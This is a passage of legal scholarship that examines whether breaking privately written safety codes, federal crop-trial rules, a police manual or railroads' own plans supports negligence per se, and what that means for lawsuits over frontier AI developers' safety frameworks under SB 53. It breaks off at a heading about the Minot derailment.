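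Hillman sued the utility, alleging that its installation violated both the National Electrical Code and the National Electrical Safety Code, which covers utilities' lines and equipment. The trial judge told the jurors that such violations would be negligence per se, and they found for Hillman. The judge then decided that the instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial. In *Hillman v. Northern Wasco County PUD* (1958), the Oregon Supreme Court agreed that the instruction was wrong because neither code had validly become Oregon law.

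Oregon's legislature itself had adopted the National Electrical Code. Its statute required electrical installations to follow the code "as approved by the American Standards Association", the private predecessor of the American National Standards Institute. A state commissioner had to keep the latest edition on file, and the edition on file on July 1 became the state's electrical code for the next fiscal year. The association could therefore change Oregon's law by approving a new edition, without anyone in Oregon having to agree.

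Oregon's constitution gives lawmaking power to the legislature and forbids most laws that depend on another body's authority to take effect. The court had already relied on those provisions to strike down two schemes in which businesses made their own rules. One gave legal force to marketing agreements that most of an industry had written and the governor had approved. The other let a state board set minimum haircut prices once 70 percent of a county's barbers had agreed on them. Justice McAllister saw no difference in principle between these schemes and the electrical statute. He accepted that the association did useful work, but held that the legislature could not give lawmaking power to a private body, however well qualified.

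A 1921 law let the state's Public Service Commission make safety rules for power lines after a hearing, and no one disputed the law's validity. In 1923 the commission held a hearing and adopted parts of the safety code's third edition, "together with any subsequent changes" by the National Bureau of Standards or its successor. Hillman relied on rules from the March 1948 edition, which the commission had never considered.

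The Bureau, a federal agency, was formally the code's author. But McAllister quoted the 1948 preface, in which the Bureau said it had given the final say to committees working under the private association's procedures. The code contained compromises between conflicting aims, and the Bureau had accepted some details it might not approve. McAllister held that the commission could adopt a particular edition after a hearing, but could not perform its duty to protect Oregonians by "blindly accepting in advance" whatever came later. He declared the whole order void, including its adoption of the third edition, which the commission had examined.

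Hillman could still sue for ordinary negligence, under which a company handling high voltages owed the utmost care. The court barred the codes from evidence at the new trial, which is harsher than the usual treatment of unadopted codes. But experts could testify about whether the utility had installed and maintained its equipment properly, so the jurors might hear much of the same engineering advice without being told it came from a code.

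### Fixed and future editions

*Hillman* depends on the difference between two kinds of adoption. In fixed-edition adoption, a government adopts a named edition of a private standard, and later changes have no legal force until the government adopts them too. In future-edition adoption, the government adopts the standard along with any changes its author may later make.

Courts have distrusted statutes that adopt future editions of a code mainly because no public official has to consider the new text. The legislature may have had good reason to trust the edition it read, but it cannot know what the private body will write in ten years or which interests will control the drafting by then. Voters who dislike a change also have no official to blame for it.

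Adopting future editions does keep the law up to date, while adopting a fixed edition can leave old dangers in place, as with the nine-inch railing gaps in *Heath*. Oregon now deals with this by having an agency adopt new editions one at a time. The Oregon Legislature's *ORS 757.035* requires the state's utility commission to adopt the 1973 edition of the safety code or a later one. The commission can choose a later edition only if it is "in effect on the date of adoption", so it can't repeat the mistake of 1923. The current rule, the Oregon Administrative Rules' *Construction, Operation, and Maintenance of Electrical Supply and Communication Lines*, specifies the 2023 edition and its approval date, April 25, 2022. A newer edition will have no force under that rule until the commission amends it.

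The California Building Standards Commission's *The 2025 California Electrical Code* (2025) also adopts a specific edition of the National Electrical Code, the 2023 edition, with additions and deletions by state agencies.

Other states have been less careful. The Alaska statute behind *Harned* ordered the labor department to adopt the engineers' amendments "immediately upon their promulgation", which left the department no apparent choice and came very close to adopting future editions in advance. But Dura did not challenge the statute on this ground, and the Alaska Supreme Court did not raise the point. *Harned* is good authority for applying negligence per se to an adopted private code, but it does not establish that a state may adopt editions that have not yet been written.

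Minnesota gives future editions a weaker effect. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), the "then most current edition" of either electrical code is prima facie evidence of accepted safety standards, meaning that it establishes those standards unless someone rebuts it. A private body has much less power when its revisions count only as evidence than when they bind everyone.

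### Private lawmaking in California and New York

California's courts make the same distinction as Oregon's. In *Agnew v. City of Culver City* (1956), which McAllister cited in *Hillman*, the California Court of Appeal considered city ordinances that required electrical equipment to carry a private laboratory's label and installations to follow the National Electrical Code. The court held those provisions void and found that courts elsewhere had "universally condemned" similar ones.

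A later dispute between two private associations produced a clear statement of the rule. The International Conference of Building Officials, which also published the Uniform Building Code, had long worked with a plumbing association on a joint code for heating and ventilation. The plumbing association ended the arrangement in 1993, and each group published its own version. California chose the building officials' 1994 edition. The plumbing association sued, arguing that a statute listing the joint code required the state to use the last joint edition, from 1991.

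The California Court of Appeal, in *International Assn. of Plumbing etc. Officials v. California Building Stds. Com.* (1997), rejected this reading, partly because it would have let a private group block new state rules by refusing to publish. The legislature may encourage private groups to help draft rules, but may not let them enact rules with the force of law. If it adopts a private code directly, it can adopt "only an existing version".

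Neither case involved a business that wrote rules for itself. The nearest California precedent for that concerns logging. Under the state's Forest Practice Act, a five-member committee in each forest district wrote the rules for private timber operations. Four members were timber owners or operators, and the fifth, from the State Board of Forestry, could vote only to break a tie. Two-thirds of the private timber ownership voting in the district then had to approve the rules. The board could approve or reject them but could not write its own. Rules the board approved had the force of law.

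The California Court of Appeal held this system unconstitutional in *Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors* (1971). Earlier decisions, including *Kugler v. Yocum*, required the legislature to settle truly fundamental issues itself and to provide safeguards against abuse of any power it delegated. The timber act set no standards for preventing erosion or floods and left the rules to people who would profit from logging as cheaply as possible. The board's approval was not a sufficient safeguard because no one could impose a better rule without the owners' consent.

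New York's best-known case on private delegation is *Fink v. Cole* (1951). The state had let the Jockey Club, a private corporation, decide who could get a licence to take part in horse racing, and the Court of Appeals struck the arrangement down. The club controlled other people's access to a trade, so the case does not settle whether a statute can make a company follow rules it writes for itself.

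### How a framework differs from an electrical code

California's current electrical code took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as SB 53. Before anyone had to obey the electrical code, state agencies had chosen an edition of the privately written code, amended it and filed their changes. SB 53 made developers follow their own frameworks without any such steps.

In *Alderman's*, the fire marshal had adopted the rule about boiler-room doors, but no official has adopted a developer's promise to run a particular test. This difference gives a developer its first argument against a claim of negligence per se.

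It also matters who writes the rules. Many competing interests negotiated the code that the utility in *Hillman* faced, and anyone can submit proposals to the electrical code's panels. A framework's only author is the company that will pay for the precautions. In that respect it is closer to the timber owners' rules, though those at least needed a public board's approval.

The developer's strongest argument concerns revisions. The framework statutes work much like laws that adopt future editions of a private code in advance, because a new version of a framework becomes binding without any public act. Oregon's void electrical statute was arguably stricter, since a public official had to hold a copy of each edition and the changeover came on a fixed date.

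A plaintiff can reply that the legislatures did not delegate any lawmaking. They set the duty themselves by requiring a developer to follow the framework it publishes. That duty stays the same however often the framework changes, just as a law that makes shops honour their advertised prices does not let shops legislate about prices. A framework also binds only the company that wrote it, whereas the American Standards Association could impose duties on a utility in The Dalles, and a majority of barbers could help fix the prices the others charged. Even the *Bayside* court quoted a federal decision, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.*, that condemned giving one person power "to regulate the business of another".

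This reply would probably defeat a constitutional challenge to the framework duty, but *Bayside* makes that less certain in California. The court extended the cases about competitors to protect the public, which suffers when loggers write lax rules for themselves. A lax AI framework could harm the public in the same way. The plaintiff's best response is that the timber act, as the court read it, displaced the county's permit system, so the industry's rules were the only ones. The framework statutes preserve ordinary negligence suits, so a framework is not the public's only legal protection.

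The reply creates a problem for the plaintiff, because a legislature that delegated less also decided less about safety. When Minnesota's fire marshal adopted the 1982 fire code, a public body accepted that boiler rooms need fire doors, and a jury had a reason to defer to that judgment. A duty to keep one's word includes no such judgment about safety, so the plaintiff still has to explain why breaking a promise amounts to a lack of care.

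The judge may supply the missing public approval by choosing to borrow the clause as the standard of care. By the time of a trial, the relevant version of the framework is fixed, and the judge can read the disputed clause before deciding whether it is suitable. But a judge could examine an unadopted engineering code just as closely, and courts still treat such codes only as evidence. The plaintiff would have to persuade the judge that the framework should be treated differently because a statute orders the developer to comply with it.

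## Genetically modified rice: rules that leave the method to the developer

The codes in those cases specified what builders and utilities had to install and how far apart to put it. Federal rules on field trials of genetically modified crops instead require results, such as keeping the plants out of the wider environment, and leave the methods to the company running the trial. When an experimental rice turned up in the American harvest in 2006, growers argued that the company responsible had broken those rules and was therefore negligent per se. The judge agreed that it had broken them but rejected the claim of negligence per se. The growers then went to trial on ordinary negligence and won.

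### How the rice escaped

Bayer CropScience had three varieties of rice that were genetically engineered to survive one of its weedkillers. The U.S. Department of Agriculture had cleared two for general growing, but Bayer never sold them because important export markets had not approved them. The department had not cleared the third, LLRICE601. According to *USDA Concludes Genetically Engineered Rice Investigation*, a Louisiana State University research station grew LLRICE601 under a Bayer contract from 1999 to 2001, at the same time as an ordinary variety called Cheniere.

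*Preventative v. Punitive* (Bragg, 2020) recounts what followed. In 2006 Riceland Foods, the world's largest rice miller, found engineered material in some of its rice, and tests eventually showed LLRICE601 in Cheniere at about six grains in 10,000. Federal agencies saw no danger to health, but within days of the department's announcement on August 18, Japan had banned American long-grain rice and the European Union had demanded proof that shipments were free of LLRICE601. In their complaint, the growers put their losses from the fall in prices at roughly $150 million. The department cleared LLRICE601 as well in November, but that did not make the earlier release lawful.

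A federal panel sent the growers' suits to Judge Catherine Perry in St. Louis. The Los Angeles Times' *Farmers denied class-action suit* reported that she refused to combine them into a class action because the claims were too different. The parties therefore prepared a series of test trials.

### A broken rule that set no standard of care

The growers based their negligence per se claim on Part 340 of the federal agriculture regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Introduction of Organisms and Products Altered or Produced Through Genetic Engineering* (2019). The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), a branch of the Department of Agriculture, administers it. A company may test some engineered plants without a permit if it notifies APHIS and meets six performance standards. In substance, it must:

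- ship and store the plants so that they do not spread;
- plant them so that they do not mix with plants outside the trial;
- keep track of them, and contain or destroy whatever it no longer needs;
- leave no live organism in them that could pass on the new genes;
- run the trial so that neither the plants nor their offspring persist in the environment;
- clear away or control any plants that come up in later seasons.

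None of these standards specifies a planting distance or a way to clean a harvester.

The growers said Bayer had violated the standards because its rice had escaped and persisted. Bayer answered that the rules allowed small accidental traces. The judge disagreed and barred Bayer's experts from testifying otherwise, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Food & Beverage Litigation Update* (2009). She later wrote in *Texana Rice Mill, LTD et al v. Bayer CropScience LP et al* (2011) that the undisputed facts showed a violation "because the required result was not met".

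But on October 9, 2009, she had dismissed the Missouri growers' negligence per se claim, and over the next two years she did the same with claims by plaintiffs from other states. She explained in the 2011 order that the regulations cannot support such a claim because "those performance standards do not provide a standard of care."

Open Legal Blog Archive's *Partial Summary Judgment Granted in Genetically Modified Rice MDL* (2009) explains the point with the example of a staircase. If a building code requires each stair riser to be six inches tall, a builder can follow it, and building a riser of another height may be negligence per se. If the code requires only that the height not be dangerous, it leaves open what is reasonable.

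The comparison is useful but slightly off. "Not dangerous" is vague, like the phrases that failed in *Heath*, whereas a jury could easily decide whether engineered rice had persisted in the environment. Bayer's violation depended on one issue of fact, which is all that the Ohio test in *Eisenhuth* requires, and nobody seriously disputed that fact. The rice rules had a different defect, which was that they clearly stated what must not happen but not how a careful company would prevent it.

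Many safety codes also prescribe a kind of result. The eight-foot clearance in *Abeita* governed where a wire hung, and the utility could choose how to hang it. But the utility could measure the clearance and correct any error before anyone got hurt. A company growing rice outdoors depends on the wind and other people's machinery, and may not learn for years that its rice has escaped. If every escape counted as negligence, the company would be liable even if it had taken all sensible precautions. A rule that required only those precautions would repeat the ordinary duty of care. The court in *Chadbourne* faced the same choice over a dog that was plainly "at large".

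There is a respectable argument for the growers. Federal regulators had decided that no escape was acceptable, and a definite rule may demand more than ordinary care, as Bosson accepted in *Heath*. A jury that excuses an escape because the company was careful is arguably using the "dispensing power" that Cardozo denied it. The usual reply is that negligence per se is still negligence, and that a reasonable attempt to comply is a recognised excuse. Once Bayer raised that excuse, the main question at trial would still have been whether its precautions were reasonable.

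Even so, the burden of proof could matter. Under California's presumption of negligence, a violator can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. If the presumption applied to a rule about results, not every failure would be a breach, but the company would have to explain its precautions. That seems fair where only the company has the records. The rice cases did not test this, and the ruling is a federal trial judge's view of several other states' law, which does not bind any state court.

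### What ordinary negligence still offered

After the dismissal, the growers had to prove that Bayer had been careless in trials almost a decade earlier. That was hard because nobody knew exactly how the rice had escaped. The Department of Agriculture investigated but took no enforcement action against Bayer, for lack of evidence.

Some of the evidence favoured Bayer. Thomas Redick and Bryan Endres report in the American Agricultural Law Association's *Agricultural Law Update* (2009) that the university's researcher had planted LLRICE601 at ten times the distance the department recommended. But there were open questions about whether Bayer had supervised the trials properly. These included whether it had checked if the trials were too close to fields growing foundation seed, the stock from which growers' seed descends, and whether it had looked for escapes. It was also unclear whether Bayer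 had made sure that the university's staff cleaned their boots and equipment, stored the rice properly and kept adequate records. The first jury also heard that Bayer's predecessor had let StarLink corn, approved only for animal feed and fuel, get into human food.

That jury found Bayer negligent in December 2009. It awarded one farmer $1.96 million and another, who had given up growing rice, $53,336, according to GMWatch's *$2 million verdict against Bayer*. It refused to add punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. Later juries were harsher. These are the farmers' verdicts that Bragg reports:

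| Date | Plaintiffs | Compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Two from Missouri | about $2 million | none |
| February 2010 | Three from Arkansas and Mississippi | $1.5 million | none |
| March 2010 | One from Arkansas | $532,643 | $500,000 |
| April 2010 | Twelve from Arkansas | $5.9 million | $42 million |
| July 2010 | One from Louisiana | $500,248 | none listed |
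| August 2010 | Six from Arkansas | $940,000 | none listed |

The April award, by far the largest, came from a state court, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld it in 2011. Bayer first settled in October 2010, paying three Texas farmers $290,000 shortly before their trial. According to news reports that Bragg cites, Riceland won a $136.8 million verdict in March 2011, and Bayer reached a $750 million general settlement with farmers that July.

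The growers recovered a great deal of money without negligence per se, but the federal rules still helped them. Redick and Endres explain that Bayer had a common-law duty to stop the rice from escaping partly because federal law required strict containment. When the judge considered in 2011 whether that duty protected rice mills and dryers as well as farmers, she relied on a finding in the Plant Protection Act, the statute behind Part 340, that the spread of plant pests or weeds could badly damage export markets. She also rejected Bayer's defence that it had complied with every regulation. A person injured by an AI model could use the framework statutes in the same way, citing their definition of catastrophic risk to show what harm a developer should have foreseen and guarded against.

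But the violation may have had little effect at trial. According to Redick and Endres, the judge considered the regulatory scheme relevant to the standard of care but let neither side use compliance or non-compliance as evidence on liability. That is less than section 288B of the Restatement allows. A plaintiff who fails to establish negligence per se therefore can't be sure the jury will be allowed to count the violation against the defendant.

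The growers had other advantages that an AI plaintiff may lack. Thousands of them had suffered the same kind of loss, so their lawyers could spread the cost of experts over many claims. Bayer's employees also admitted in testimony that they had known the rice might escape and that an escape would hurt the European market. The lack of negligence per se would be a much greater obstacle for someone injured alone by a model whose test records are confidential.

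### Acts, results and plans

Regulators have a third option besides telling companies what to do and telling them what to achieve. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished three kinds of regulation by the stage of a company's work at which the government steps in:

| What the law prescribes | Coglianese and Lazer's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Technology-based regulation | Install a fire door in the boiler room |
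| Results | Performance-based regulation | Let no trial plants persist in the environment |
| Planning | Management-based regulation | Identify the hazards in a food factory and write procedures to control them |

They argued that planning rules make most sense when companies differ too much for one set of precautions to suit them all and the government can't easily measure the result it wants. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. Developers know more about their models than any agency does, and a state can't measure how well a company prevents catastrophes by counting how many occur. The framework statutes therefore require developers to plan.

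By itself, a duty to plan is even less useful to an injured person than a duty to achieve a result. The rice growers could at least show that something forbidden had happened. If a law requires only a plan, a company can comply by writing a bad one. Some laws do require only a plan. Massachusetts, for example, requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less of them but does not make them carry out the plan.

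The framework statutes go further by ordering the developer to comply with what it wrote. The law then requires more than planning, so a court has to look at what each clause of the framework requires. OpenAI's statement that it encrypts its model weights describes an act. Its undertaking not to deploy a model without measures that "sufficiently minimize risk" is closer to a result, and a vague one. Anthropic's promise of a risk report every few months is a commitment to more planning. A framework can therefore be more definite than Part 340 in some clauses and less definite in others.

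The rice ruling matters most for clauses that promise a definite result. A developer might write in its framework, "No unauthorised person will obtain the weights of an unreleased model." A jury could easily decide whether a theft had occurred, but on the judge's reasoning the theft would not prove that the developer had been careless, because a determined thief might defeat excellent security. The clause "We will keep the weights encrypted at all times" would be more useful to a plaintiff, even though it promises less, because it describes something the developer can do or fail to do.

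An attorney general, by contrast, could seek a penalty for a theft however good the security was, because the duty to comply is strict and the theft would break the first clause. Federal crop regulators have brought such a case. APHIS's *Noncompliance History* records that the agency filed a complaint against The Scotts Company for failing to meet the performance standards in trials of an engineered grass, and that the company settled in November 2007. No court ruled on the complaint, but in filing it APHIS treated standards of this kind as enforceable duties.

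A developer's lawyers therefore have to choose between promising a result and promising an act. Promising a result exposes the company to penalties for failures it couldn't prevent, but it may be safer in a negligence suit than promising an act, which is within the company's power to carry out.

### Whether Bayer's own procedures were the standard

Under APHIS's *Notification Guidance* for Part 340, a company that wants to run a trial without a permit submits standard operating procedures describing how it will meet the six performance standards. It may use the agency's template or write its own. The procedures could supply the specifics that the standards lack, such as a planting distance, a cleaning routine and a schedule for checking the field afterwards.

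The growers do not seem to have argued that Bayer's procedures set the standard of care. According to the 2011 order, their negligence per se claim rested on Bayer's failure to comply with Part 340. Neither that order nor Redick and Endres's account of the 2009 opinion mentions an argument based on the company's protocols, so the judge apparently had no occasion to rule on one. Bayer's duty did include making sure that the people it chose to test the rice "followed proper procedures", but she treated this as part of ordinary care and did not tie it to any document Bayer had written.

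The argument would have been difficult under Part 340. The regulation requires a company to meet the performance standards, and the written procedures describe how the company expects to do so. A company that departed from its procedures but kept its plants contained would still have met the standards. Under the framework statutes, departing from the framework is itself the violation. That difference is an AI plaintiff's best reason for saying the rice ruling does not apply.

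Relying on Bayer's procedures might not have helped the growers much in any case. The university's researcher had planted the rice at three times the distance Bayer recommended, which would have met a standard of care based on Bayer's figure, and the rice still escaped. The growers would have needed a different written rule, perhaps on cleaning or storage, and proof that someone broke it and that the breach let the rice escape.

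## The Long Beach police manual: a standard written by the defendant

Many companies write safety rules that no law requires. In a negligence suit, breaking such a rule is usually evidence of carelessness at most. The California Supreme Court once gave much more weight to the violation of a police manual, but the state legislature then reversed that decision.

### Rules a company adopts voluntarily

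Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. The store's employee manual explained how to deal with spills, and the trial judge gave the jury an instruction based on it. The jury awarded her $600,000, but the Indiana Supreme Court overturned the award in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002). As Sanders explains in *Instruction based on store's safety manual improper*, the instruction replaced an objective standard, ordinary care, with a subjective one based on what Wal-Mart expected of its staff. A later opinion published by the Indiana Courts (2010) applied the same reasoning to a school. The jury instruction in that case would have let jurors find the school negligent just because it had not formed a first aid team.

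Even a definite rule may not help the plaintiff. Discount Tire had a policy of not servicing tires more than ten years old, but its staff moved a customer's 14-year-old tires from the back of his car to the front. Four months later one of them came apart, and the customer and his son died in the crash. A jury could have found that the company broke its policy from the tires' age alone. But an appeals court held that the industry's standard of care controlled, according to defence lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law. The plaintiff's own expert had called the policy "one step higher than other tire retailers".

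The usual justification is that a careful company may promise more than the law demands. If its own rules set the standard, it would be worse off than a competitor that promised less. According to a Texas opinion quoted by JD Supra, this would "unfairly penalize health care providers who strive for excellence".

Under section 13 of the American Law Institute's newer Restatement, departing from an industry's custom is evidence of negligence but does not require the jury to find negligence. One company's private rule can hardly bind a jury more firmly than the custom of a whole industry.

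States disagree about whether the jury should see a defendant's internal rule. California generally allows it. *Davis v. Johnson* (1954), quoted in the law review comment *Violation of Police Department Internal Regulation Creates Rebuttable Presumption of Negligence* (1979), treats the breach of a company rule as "a circumstance to be considered". But in the New York case *Branham v. Loews Orpheum Cinemas*, the court held that judges must exclude internal rules that demand more than reasonable care, according to USLAW's *internal policies the manage risk without raising standards of care*. The plaintiff, who had tripped over a child in a cinema aisle, had relied on the cinema's policy of checking its aisles every 15 to 20 minutes.

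Even when a court excludes a defendant's internal rule, it can consider evidence that the defendant knew of the danger the rule addressed. In a New York case published by FindLaw, a child fell from an unguarded top bunk. The court would not treat the breach of a policy that exceeded reasonable care as evidence of negligence. But a maintenance director's testimony that staff knew unguarded bunks were dangerous was enough to raise a question for trial.

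The best reason to show jurors a company's rules is that the company knows its own work. James Wright's *Police Shootings* (1981) describes *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles*, a 1968 case in which an officer answering a bank robbery call drove into a blind intersection at 30 to 60 miles per hour and killed another driver. Police training bulletins had advised officers to slow to 15 miles per hour when crossing such an intersection against the signal. California's Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the bulletins, because such directives can show how an employer has balanced efficiency against public safety. A frontier AI framework could be useful evidence for the same reason.

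### The shooting of Roland Peterson

In October 1972, Thomas Rabuchin, a student in Long Beach, California, saw his stolen stereo in Roland Peterson's apartment and called the police. The police radio wrongly reported a burglary in progress there. Officer Dennis Vershaw arrived, saw Peterson swing down from a third-floor balcony, and shouted at him to stop. When Peterson kept running, Vershaw shot him in the head. Vershaw had seen no weapon and heard no report of violence.

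The state's Penal Code excused an officer who killed a fleeing felon when necessary to make an arrest, although courts disagreed about whether it covered non-violent felonies. Section 4242 of the Long Beach police manual was stricter. It allowed an officer to shoot a fleeing adult only if the suspected crime involved deadly force or the threat of it, and only if delay would create a substantial risk that the suspect would kill or seriously injure someone.

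Peterson's parents sued Vershaw and the city. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, found that Vershaw had broken section 4242 but had acted as a reasonable and prudent officer. The judge considered the manual a set of guidelines rather than a minimum standard of care, so the parents lost.

The California Court of Appeal had taken a similar view in *Vallas v. City of Chula Vista* (1976). An officer had shot a man wanted over bad cheques, after firing two warning shots that the local police manual forbade. The jury saw the manual and still found for the officer. The appeals court refused to presume negligence because it regarded a police department as part of a public entity, not as a public entity itself.

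### Why the majority presumed negligence

In *Peterson v. City of Long Beach* (1979), the Supreme Court of California rejected that view by four votes to three and reversed the judgment. The decision depended on California's presumption of negligence, which is set out in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 669* (1967). The presumption applies to anyone who violates "a statute, ordinance, or regulation of a public entity" and thereby causes death or injury, subject to the usual conditions about the type of harm and the protected class. A police manual is not a statute or an ordinance, so the court had to decide whether section 4242 was a regulation of a public entity.

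Justice Newman, writing for the majority, first considered who had issued section 4242. The Evidence Code defines a public entity to include a "public agency", and the official commentary extends the definition to "every form of public authority". Newman thought that covered the offices of the city manager and the police chief, who had prescribed the section in June 1972. The city's charter gave them the authority to do so by subjecting the police to "such rules and regulations as the City Manager may prescribe".

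He then rejected the trial judge's description of section 4242 as mere guidelines, because it contained commands such as "An officer shall not discharge a firearm".

Finally, the Government Code defined a regulation as a rule "having the force of law" that an official adopts under powers granted by a constitution, statute, charter or ordinance. Newman held that section 4242 met this definition too. This is the least supported part of his reasoning. James Wright complained that the opinion never identified the specific grant of power behind the manual. A footnote in the opinion does quote the charter, but the charter shows only that the city manager could make rules for the police, not that those rules defined what the police owed the public.

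Newman also didn't examine whether section 4242 was definite enough. An officer had to judge whether "all other means" had failed and whether the risk was "substantial". Under *Perry*, the need for those judgments might have disqualified the rule. *Peterson* is therefore poor authority for basing a presumption on a vague clause in a framework.

Vershaw could rebut the presumption by showing that he had acted like a prudent person "who desired to comply with the law". The trial judge's finding that he had acted reasonably was not enough, because the judge had not considered whether Vershaw was trying to obey section 4242. The only evidence on this point suggested that he had not thought of the section before firing. He also could not rely on a wish to follow the Penal Code, which at most permitted the shooting.

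An AI developer could find this test hard to meet. Suppose its engineers skipped a promised safety evaluation because they had a better one. Their decision might be reasonable, but a developer that wanted to comply could have amended its framework first, which the framework statutes make easy. The power to amend makes a framework look less like law, but it would also make a breach harder to excuse.

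### The dissent

Justice Richardson, writing for the three dissenters, thought a police manual was arguably not a public entity's regulation. He mainly objected that section 4242 was never meant to define the care that officers owed the public, so it would be unfair to presume negligence from its breach. The department had asked more of its officers than the Penal Code did, partly to protect them and the city from lawsuits. Richardson found it "highly ironic" that such a rule could be the sole basis for liability. The parents' lawyers had conceded on appeal that breaking the manual was not equivalent to breaking a statute.

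His evidence of the manual's purpose was more mixed than he suggested. It came from *Long Beach Police Officers Assn. v. City of Long Beach*, in which officers had tried to block section 4242, partly because plaintiffs might use it against them. The California Court of Appeal described the section's purpose as training and guidance, but it also recognised that the section was intended as a standard of care, according to *Violation of Police Department Internal Regulation Creates Rebuttable Presumption of Negligence*. The court reassured the officers that a defendant could still argue that the manual was stricter than the law's minimum.

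Newman's ruling removed most of the value of that reassurance. When a broken rule is only evidence, a defendant can tell the jury that it promised more than ordinary care requires. Under the presumption, the defendant has to explain why it failed to comply, so that argument no longer rebuts the claim of negligence.

Richardson also feared that police departments would stop writing rules. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) agreed, even though it had filed a brief supporting the parents, and warned that liability based on a manual alone would "simply deter police departments from making rules of conduct at all". The American Bar Association's standards for policing advised that breaking a department's policy should not necessarily lead to liability, because good policies often demand more than the law. Newman rejected the ACLU's argument in a footnote, with several citations but little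 explanation.

### Whether liability discourages clear rules

Some evidence already supported the ACLU's concern. In 1973 a law professor named Uelmen published a survey of the firearms policies of all fifty police departments in Los Angeles County. According to James Wright, Uelmen concluded that *Dillenbeck* and a later case about a firearms manual had deterred some police administrators from stating their policies clearly. Those decisions only let juries consider the documents as evidence, so the deterrent effect does not depend on a presumption of negligence, though a presumption would probably strengthen it.

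Uelmen thought the administrators were mistaken, because a clear policy makes officers behave more consistently and so should reduce the incidents that lead to lawsuits. A department without one also risks a claim that it failed to train its officers. This is a good reply if clear rules prevent enough harm to outweigh the extra liability when someone breaks them. That may be true of a rule officers use every day. It is less obvious for a precaution against a rare disaster, because violations are easy to prove even when the precaution's benefit is hard to see.

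The survey also suggests that *Peterson* would have applied unevenly. Some departments let their officers use deadly force whenever the Penal Code allowed it, while Long Beach had one of the stricter policies. Uelmen attributed the differences mainly to the personal philosophies of the police chiefs. If Vershaw had worked for a department whose policy repeated the Penal Code, the same shot might not have broken any local rule.

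Wright doubted that departments would abandon written policies. He expected them to word their manuals to avoid liability, and worried that the wording might be too vague to guide anyone.

### The legislature's response

California's legislature overruled *Peterson* by adding section 669.1 to the Evidence Code. The first version applied only to events on or after January 1, 1984, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), a federal appeals case about a man who died after an officer put him in a choke hold. He died in 1982, two months after the city's Police Commission restricted choke holds, so *Peterson* still applied. But the Ninth Circuit held that an instruction on the presumption could not have changed the verdict, because the jury had found the officers' conduct reasonable and therefore not a violation. That inference is doubtful, since the trial judge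 in *Peterson* found that Vershaw acted reasonably and still broke the manual.

Counsel Stack's *California § 669.1* (1987) records that the legislature repealed an earlier section 669.1 and enacted the current version in 1987. That year lawmakers were considering nine linked bills, including one under which government employees would not be negligent simply because they had broken their agencies' rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Pass 9 Measures on Liability Limits* (1987) describes the package as a compromise between local governments and trial lawyers. The lawyers usually opposed limits on lawsuits, but they supported these partly to split local governments from businesses that wanted their own limits.

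Businesses did object. According to the Los Angeles Times' *9 Bills Limiting Governmental Liability Pass Key State Panels*, Assemblyman Tom McClintock argued that several of the protections should also cover the private sector and complained that the package would divide the legal system into "the privileged and the unprivileged". The 1987 law may therefore reflect this bargain more than Richardson's view of the purpose of a safety manual.

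Under section 669.1, reproduced by Public.Law, a state or local government's manual for its employees does not count as a statute, ordinance or regulation unless the government has formally adopted it as one. A state agency adopts a regulation by following the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which gives the public notice of a proposed rule and a chance to comment. Section 669.1 does not change the rules on evidence, so a jury can still consider an officer's breach of a manual, as the jury in *Vallas* did, but it does not have to presume negligence.

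Also in 1987, the legislature tried a different approach to police car chases. *Colvin v. City of Gardena* (Cal. Ct. App. 1992) explains that a public agency could gain immunity from liability for chases by adopting a pursuit policy that met a statute's requirements, which gave agencies a reason to write one. SB 53 offers developers no comparable protection from negligence suits in return for a detailed framework.

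### What the two sections mean for a framework

An AI developer is not a public entity, so its framework cannot be a regulation under section 669, even on Newman's generous reading. A plaintiff would have to rely on a violation of SB 53 itself. Section 669.1 does not expressly prevent this, because it applies only to government rules for government employees.

The developer can still draw a useful argument from *Peterson*. The Long Beach charter subjected the police to rules that the city manager would write later, much as SB 53 orders a developer to follow a document it writes itself. The legislature decided that such an arrangement was not enough to support a presumption of negligence, even though public officials wrote the rules. A private company's framework has a weaker claim to be law, since no public body has to approve it.

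But SB 53 imposes a different kind of duty from the charter, because it lets the state seek a penalty when a developer breaks its framework. The charter let the city manager govern a department, and nothing in *Peterson* suggests that the state could fine the city for each breach of the manual. The legislature also excluded some documents from the presumption in section 669.1 but put no such exclusion in SB 53. That omission helps the plaintiff only a little, because lawmakers may not have considered the question.

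Richardson's point about purpose is harder for some developers to use. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate framework for legal compliance, so neither can easily describe that document as a set of voluntary goals. Even so, a compliance framework may promise precautions that exceed ordinary care. The developer could argue that the legislature wanted to inform the public about those precautions, not to make them the standard in a negligence suit.

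In New York, a developer might try to keep such a promise from the jury by relying on *Branham*, but the cinema in that case was free to ignore its policy. The plaintiff would argue that a published document is not an internal rule when a statute orders the company to follow it.

The ACLU's fear that nobody would write rules hardly applies to frontier AI, because the framework statutes require large developers to write them. But a developer could still write vague rules, covering all ten required topics in general terms and keeping its exact tests and limits in private instructions to its engineers. Breaking those instructions would be evidence of negligence at most, and the public would learn less about the developer's precautions.

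Negligence per se would give developers another reason to avoid precise promises, because a developer that broke one could no longer argue in its defense that it had promised more than ordinary care required.

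## Railroads' own safety plans

Congress has been more willing than California's legislature to let injured people rely on safety rules that the defendant wrote. Since 2007, a federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 20106(b), has preserved state damages suits alleging that a railroad broke "its own plan, rule, or standard that it created pursuant to a regulation" or a federal order. This is the closest statutory parallel to a claim based on a frontier AI framework, which the law also requires a company to write.

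### The derailment at Minot

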